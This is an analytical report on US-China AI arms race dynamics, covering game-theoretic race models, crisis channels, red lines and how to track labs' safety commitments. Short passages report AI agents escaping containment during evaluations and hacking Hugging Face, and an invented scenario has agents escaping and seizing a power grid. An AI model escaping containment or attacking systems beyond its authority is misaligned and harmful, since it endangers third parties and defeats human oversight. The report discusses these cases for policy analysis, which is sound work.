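# Red lines, crisis communication channels and safety space in AI arms races

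## What an AI arms race is, and three ways to manage its risks

An AI arms race is a competition between states, and the companies within them, to gain advanced artificial intelligence first, in which each side's progress pushes the others to hurry. The main rivals are the United States and China. Their companies compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late October 2026, for example, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. States and companies in a hurry may test less, release models sooner and interpret their rivals' actions in the worst way.

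Rivals can limit that danger without ending the competition. One way is to agree on red lines, meaning acts, uses or capabilities that the parties treat as off limits, with an expected response if someone crosses one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control, which Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes as a clear red line in an essay collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

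Governments can also keep a crisis channel, a standing, agreed way to reach each other quickly in an emergency. It is popularly called a "hotline", after the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Having a number to call is not enough. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

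A crisis channel is one kind of confidence-building measure. These measures are modest steps, such as notifications or visits, that reduce the risk that rivals will misread each other, without limiting their forces. In September 2026, Washington proposed another such measure, under which the two governments would notify each other of dangerous AI incidents.

Safety space is the time, money and capability that a developer or state can give up for safety without losing its place in the race. For example, a company can spend three months testing a model and still release first if it is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, but not if it is only two months ahead.

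### Who is racing

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models. The Chinese field is far more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) out of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to bind a handful of frontier developers in America but may have to bind dozens of developers in China, including some that nobody thought of as AI companies a year earlier.

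Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states drive each other, as several events in the second half of 2026 show. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

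OpenAI and Anthropic have been making their models harder to distill, and on November 19 the US Commerce Department introduced a licensing rule aimed at Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of the new safeguards. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting their products and Washington was protecting a national lead, but the effect on Chinese companies is much the same.

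The influence also runs the other way, from companies to governments. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 upset American policymakers' reassuring belief that China was six to twelve months behind. One company's product launch had become a national security problem. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to improve safety in an essay that also warned of grave danger if China took the lead. Even an advocate of slowing down judges how much slowing is safe by looking at the rival.

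### How large the gap is

The size of the American lead over China matters, and estimates from 2026 range from about two months to eight. The smaller estimates appear in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at around 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months.

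On October 27, Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index, with results much less favorable to China. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets others download and run it, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The gap was 12 points, compared with a corresponding gap of 3 points on the previous version of the index.

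The most likely explanation is that the test changed. For the first time, most of the index used private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on in advance, and the company had replaced some easier tests with harder ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, saw the same effect with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

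CAISI's method is worth a moment, because "eight months behind" sounds vaguer than it is. The center treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and plots capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, which works out to roughly a twelvefold difference in odds. The lag is the time since American models stood where the Chinese model stands now. Epoch AI, a research group with a similar composite index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high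 of fourteen.

Seven or eight months therefore looks like a better guide to general capability than two or three, though it is only an average and changes over time. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. The lag can also be shorter in a particular field. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an open-weight model from Zhipu. An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

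Five months is only slightly less than six, so the committee's example is weak evidence that the lag has collapsed. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, had also found that this earlier Chinese model performed well below the newest frontier models. It is more worrying that, in the committee's example, anyone can now download a model with the capability and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

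### The dispute over the phrase

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, he writes, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. He also argues that military spending on AI does not fit the definition of an arms race. He takes that definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Military budgets ordinarily grow 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 to 25. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget.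 In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", won by whichever organization manages to put the technology to use.

Others object to the phrase because of its effect on policy. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argue that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than racing. Scharre criticized the phrase more sharply in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that a country that believes it is in a race will rush out unsafe systems and endanger itself as much as its opponents.

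Scharre is right under Wallace's definition, but that definition counts military budgets, and companies pay for most of frontier AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Scharre argues that private money mostly does not buy weapons, so it makes the word "arms" even less apt. That settles what to call the competition, but not whether one side's progress makes the other hurry.

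The security dilemma is a more useful idea for that question. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, defined it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states respond, and everyone may end up worse off. This can happen at any level of spending. Scharre accepts that military AI competition is a security dilemma, so the two camps disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest.

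Scharre's main example is speed. If one military lets machines make more of its decisions because they are faster, its rival has to do the same to keep up. In the end, neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over a war. The harm comes from the rival's response. Making a rival less secure is not obviously bad in itself, as another political scientist, Charles Glaser, has pointed out, since it may deter an attack.

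Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term for the AI competition between China and the United States. In a textbook security dilemma, both states want only to keep what they have, but Qi argues that both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their own favor, and could "win the race but lose security". If fear alone drives the competition, reassurance should calm it and confidence-building measures are worthwhile, but reassurance will have limited effect if ambition drives it too. In the same volume, Lu Chuanying points out that Chinese strategy documents do not use the concept of artificial general intelligence and that Chinese policy leans toward spreading AI through the economy. The two countries may therefore have different goals.

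### Three kinds of danger

**Deliberate misuse** means directing an AI system to do harm. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

**Accident or loss of control** can happen without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sovereign Agents* (Hayum, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

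Haste also makes ordinary accidents more likely, and Scharre gives an example from well before modern AI. Under schedule pressure, the team developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so this kind of failure can happen without an arms race.

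**Misreading** occurs when one state mistakes another's accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate strike. Xiao gives no example of this having happened, but it is easy to imagine the Hugging Face agents breaking into a Chinese company instead.

An invented example shows which measure helps with which danger. Suppose Halden, an American developer, learns that a Chinese competitor will release a comparable model in ten days. Halden cuts a three-week containment test of its new agents to four days. The agents escape through a cloud supplier and, over a weekend, take over computers at a power company in Guangdong. Two cities lose power. The Chinese navy happens to be exercising near Taiwan, and officials in Beijing can see only hostile traffic from American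 servers.

Safety space would have helped earliest. If Halden had had a longer lead, or a competitor committed to the same three-week test, it would have kept to its schedule and had a decent chance of finding the hole.

On the Saturday night, a crisis channel lets an American official call a Chinese counterpart, name the company, list the servers the agents are using and explain how to block them. The call does not restore power, but it gives Beijing a possible explanation other than an attack ordered by the US government. Beijing will want details it can check for itself, because a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call.

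A red line against using AI to attack civilian power grids would not have stopped Halden's agents, because nobody decided to attack. It matters a month later, when a military cyber unit has noticed how well the agents performed and proposes using them deliberately. Its commanders then have to consider the response to a violation that both governments agreed on in advance.

The Saturday call also depends on Halden, which has to tell Washington what happened before Washington can tell anyone else. Lim and Kok point out that the notification system the United States proposed in September lacks private-sector involvement.

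## How competition reduces safety: a model of the race

Halden, the invented developer in the example above, cut its containment test from three weeks to four days because a competitor was about to release a comparable model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that kind of choice, and much of the later work on AI races extends or criticizes it. The model is crude, but it gives an exact answer for how much safety a developer can maintain under competition, and readers can change an assumption and work out the result by hand.

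### The set-up

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome, because the losers never build anything.

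A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins. At e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's success.)

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams could reach it gradually, each responding to a rival's latest cut in precautions with a small cut of its own.

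### How much safety a lead buys

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and its AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower therefore undercuts if

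s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recover the same result as a special case of a more general model and also work out the follower's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's. For a lead of 0.2 the figures are:

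| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The follower loses in every row, but its willingness to drop precautions limits how many the leader can keep. In this model, safety space is exactly Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. Halving the enmity therefore increases it as much as doubling the lead, and both sides can benefit from lower enmity, whereas only one can be ahead.

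If the teams are level, Δ is 0 and disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. That certainty is an artifact of the model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

### Adding a minimum safety level

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a rule that sets a minimum safety level, so the following illustration is not one of their results. Suppose both teams accept a minimum safety level f, each can verify that the other keeps to it, and ties go to the leader. How they would verify this is a separate and harder problem.

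The follower's safety can no longer drop below f. The leader can match the follower's best possible score with s = f + Δ, so it can now set its safety to the larger of Δ/e and f + Δ, still capped at 1. With e = 1, Δ = 0.2 and f = 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent.

The leader ends up well above the minimum because it can use its whole lead to add safety on top of it. A minimum can help even if the leader already meets it. With f = 0.1, the leader was at 0.2 before the rule and the follower was at 0. The rule raises the follower to 0.1, so the leader can go to 0.3. Whether a proposed standard helps therefore depends on whether the follower already meets it. If e is 0.5, for example, the follower is already at 0.2 and a minimum of 0.1 changes nothing.

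Whether a minimum works this well in practice depends on what else the teams can change. In the model, they can change only safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead fixes safety effort and lets each lab choose only how much of its computing power goes into making models more capable. In the base case, three labs each put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the risk falls only to about 54 percent, because the labs respond by raising their capability research to 75 percent, which is all their remaining computing power.

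Gan also looks at a rule that limits capability research for everyone. Combined with the same 25 percent safety share, the rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, but it does so by cutting capability research to less than 3 percent of computing power, which is close to a halt. A lab that restrains itself alone achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed risk at full speed. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no setting of the model makes labs race at the assumed pace, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The model's prediction that developers will use some of any safety improvement to go faster is more believable than the size it gives for this effect.

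### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The reason is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

If one of n equally uncertain teams trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance at

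s = µ/(en).

A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely pays for its own recklessness. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams reduces the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

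In Gan's model, as in the main result, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent for two to 75 percent for three and 81 percent for four or five. Both results suggest that China's many competing labs pose a greater danger than the size of the best one would indicate.

### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

The top row of that table shows the paper's most surprising result, which is that the danger increases as the teams know more. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams happen to be weak, which is less likely.

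The result is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows every team's capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it also depends on luck. In their version a better score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

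P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

Here k is a state's score and m is decisiveness. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 77 percent when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the original model. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. Below that, states in a close race gain too little from cutting corners, while states that learn they are far apart still cut fewer.

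Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Knowing the true Soviet numbers would have calmed the United States. The Sputnik launch had the opposite effect. It showed Washington how close the race was, and Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite program he had been content to leave alone. They picked these cases to illustrate the theory, and nobody measured the risk in any of them, so the cases show only that both effects can happen.

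Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models look much like that, so decisiveness may be high in AI too. If it is, public rankings that show two developers closely matched may do some harm.

That is a reason to be careful with information about capability, but it doesn't justify hiding precautions from a rival, since the minimum safety level above works only if each side can see that the other is keeping to it. Publishing the research itself is a separate case. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But in practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals read the papers too.

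### The rival just behind

In the original model, a close race is more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a close race is sometimes safer. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits. A capable laggard that badly wants to win will risk deploying a version it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the shared risk falls.

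A rival is therefore most dangerous when it is close enough to win by taking safety risks but too far behind to win without them. A Chinese developer seven or eight months behind is uncomfortably close to that position. Washington need not help such a developer catch up, because reducing enmity also lowers the danger and has fewer side effects.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can raise the total risk, because a state may deploy a somewhat safer weapon when it would have held back the more dangerous version. Gan's faster-racing labs are another example of this problem.

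In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues model the race as a repeated game. In each round, a team plays either safe, which costs money and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which moves it faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the assumption that teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so a team working one and a half times as fast as a careful rival takes 60 percent of each round's income. Both models are evolutionary, which means that more profitable strategies spread through a population and nobody has to calculate an equilibrium.

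In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game of this kind. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but increased the winner's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, people played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

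The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after an opponent's unsafe move, other things being equal. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker and reaches statistical significance in only one of the two full analyses. Both findings came from exploring the data afterwards. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, unlike a disaster that hits everyone. Still, the tendency to copy a rival's last unsafe move fits Armstrong and colleagues' claim that teams trim their precautions in turn.

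### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a slowdown is hopeless usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race.

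Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt. Their example uses these payoffs to one side:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(The printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. This must be a slip, because holding back would then always pay and there would be no dilemma.)

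Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A little trust is enough, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work. If the payoff for racing while the rival holds back were 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however much the state trusted its rival.

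The dispute is therefore about what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it gains very little, even if the assumptions of people who favor racing are correct. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be fatal to the state that built it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own democracy.

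This argument is a good reply to someone who believes in the decisive advantage. It is less persuasive to a government that wants a commercial lead or a somewhat better military, and Katzke and Futerman themselves think general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed. They also assume that states mainly want security. If Qi Haotian is right that both countries want to change the balance of power in their own favor, the payoff for winning alone is more than 2.

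The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) can be used to calculate when a race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence and pausing carries none. The result depends on C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with fairly low technological uncertainty, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that range, each state pauses even if its rival races.

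The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. This is equivalent to setting C at 0, well within the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is about the value of C, and what matters is the value leaders believe it has, whether or not they are right. When capabilities are uneven, the side that is ahead can also pause out of fear while the side that is behind takes the opportunity to race.

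It is hard to tell which game people are in from what they say. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone stopped rather than kept racing. The test is whether a company would keep to a pause if its rivals did and it could secretly continue.

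In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, when the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps racing whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Even then, both may race until disaster if each is slow to find out that the other has stopped. Faster detection mostly helps, though it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

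In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. They find a similar pattern, in which only racing is stable when risk is low, only restraint is stable when risk is high, and either can be stable in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before others react.

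An agreement needs different provisions depending on which game the states are playing. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough to persuade a state to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence only shows the state that it could overtake the rival, so the agreement also needs a response that leaves a state worse off for cheating. A crisis channel can carry evidence and reassurance, but it can do little to change the payoffs.

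### Where the assumptions fail

The original model assumes a single winner, which probably makes it underestimate the risk of accidents. Developers that lose a race keep building, and their systems can fail too. Emery-Xu and colleagues try a version in which the loser's precautions also affect safety. If both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, their formula gives a safety level 55 percent as high as in the original model. Each state's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but it now gets only part of the benefit.

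The assumption of a single winner is too pessimistic in another respect, because the loser of a real race may still benefit substantially from the technology. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the stag hunt between equals begins at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

Safety work also doesn't always slow a developer down. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is a better product, so a developer will do that much safety work whatever its rivals do. The race model covers only the safety work that does slow development, and the size of that slowdown can change. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the follower would have to cut safety twice as much to win, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster would be 60 percent instead of 80. Quicker and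 cheaper tests can therefore reduce the risk as much as a longer lead. Rivals could develop them together, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes cooperation on safety research much harder.

The derivation also assumes that both sides know the gap, but estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from two months to eight. Underestimating the lead has different consequences from overestimating it. If the true lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, a leader that believes it is ahead by only 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 80 to 90 percent with no benefit to the leader. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". A leader that believes it is ahead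 by 0.4 will choose a safety level of 0.4 and lose to a better-informed follower. Governments fear losing more than a somewhat higher risk of an accident, so when they are unsure of their lead they will tend to underestimate it.

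## Measuring whether safety space is shrinking

Nobody can measure safety space directly. In the simple race model, it equals the leader's lead divided by the enmity between the teams, but estimates of the American lead vary widely and nobody has a good measure of enmity. An assessor can only track how much safety work developers and governments do, and whether that amount is falling.

That is an imperfect substitute, because a developer with plenty of safety space may not use it. A company with a long lead might still cut its tests to save money, or because its managers think the tests are useless. The assessor therefore has to ask whether competition caused each worrying sign or was only the stated excuse. It helps to consider whether the company or government would have acted differently without the rival.

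| Indicator | Where to find data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | Developers' reports on new models, testers' accounts in the press | Automated tests are faster, and a model can do damage before its release |
| Safety promises weakened or made conditional on rivals | Published policies and their change logs | A company may break a strong promise or do more than a weak one requires |
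| Models released over staff objections | Leaks, open letters, internal complaints | Staff may object more at a company that tolerates objections |
| Safety staff leaving | Public resignations | People leave for many reasons, and new hires and transfers attract less attention |
| Officials citing a rival as the reason not to act | Speeches and interviews | Officials sometimes act anyway |

### Testing time

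There is little public data on testing time, though it sounds like the most objective of the five measures. In an article on OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The new framework relied on automated tests, backed up by in-depth reviews. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect faster testing, but we can't tell how much from the reports alone.

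In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April 20 and September 11. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. A company with such a system could find just as many problems in fewer days of this kind of testing. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered only one kind of safeguard.

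A bigger problem is that counting stops at release. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. A company could test a model for six months before releasing it while using it for its own research from the first day.

The time between the end of training and the first serious internal use would be a better measure. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models' capabilities, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Assessors could track that wait. If the company cut it to 5 days just after a rival's launch, they would have good reason to suspect competitive pressure.

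### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Promises are easier to track because companies publish them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The framework remains in use alongside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act.

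OpenAI's promise to announce a change publicly helps an assessor, who would otherwise have to infer it from the company's behavior. But one careless developer anywhere is enough to trigger the clause. A capable open-weight model might already qualify, because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

A company that wanted to drop an expensive safeguard for its own reasons could therefore wait for a careless rival and blame it. If OpenAI uses the clause, an assessor should check whether OpenAI relaxes only the protections that the rival's release has made pointless. For example, if anyone can download a model that helps with a certain kind of cyberattack, blocking the same help in ChatGPT achieves less. But the rival's release would not justify weakening the protections that keep OpenAI's model weights from being stolen.

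### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had also promised to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

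An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, all of which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
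| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the case in which the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The race model predicts the most danger in this case, yet Anthropic has made no firm commitment to delay if it arises. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other situations too. Under the current wording, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it "would strongly consider" doing so but has not committed to it.

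Anthropic's explanations differ on whether competition caused the change. In the policy, it describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. But it also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast.

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on other difficulties. The company's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and more powerful models are available before longer laboratory studies finish. Anthropic also blames an anti-regulatory political climate and says that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. It cites the research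 organization RAND, which judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

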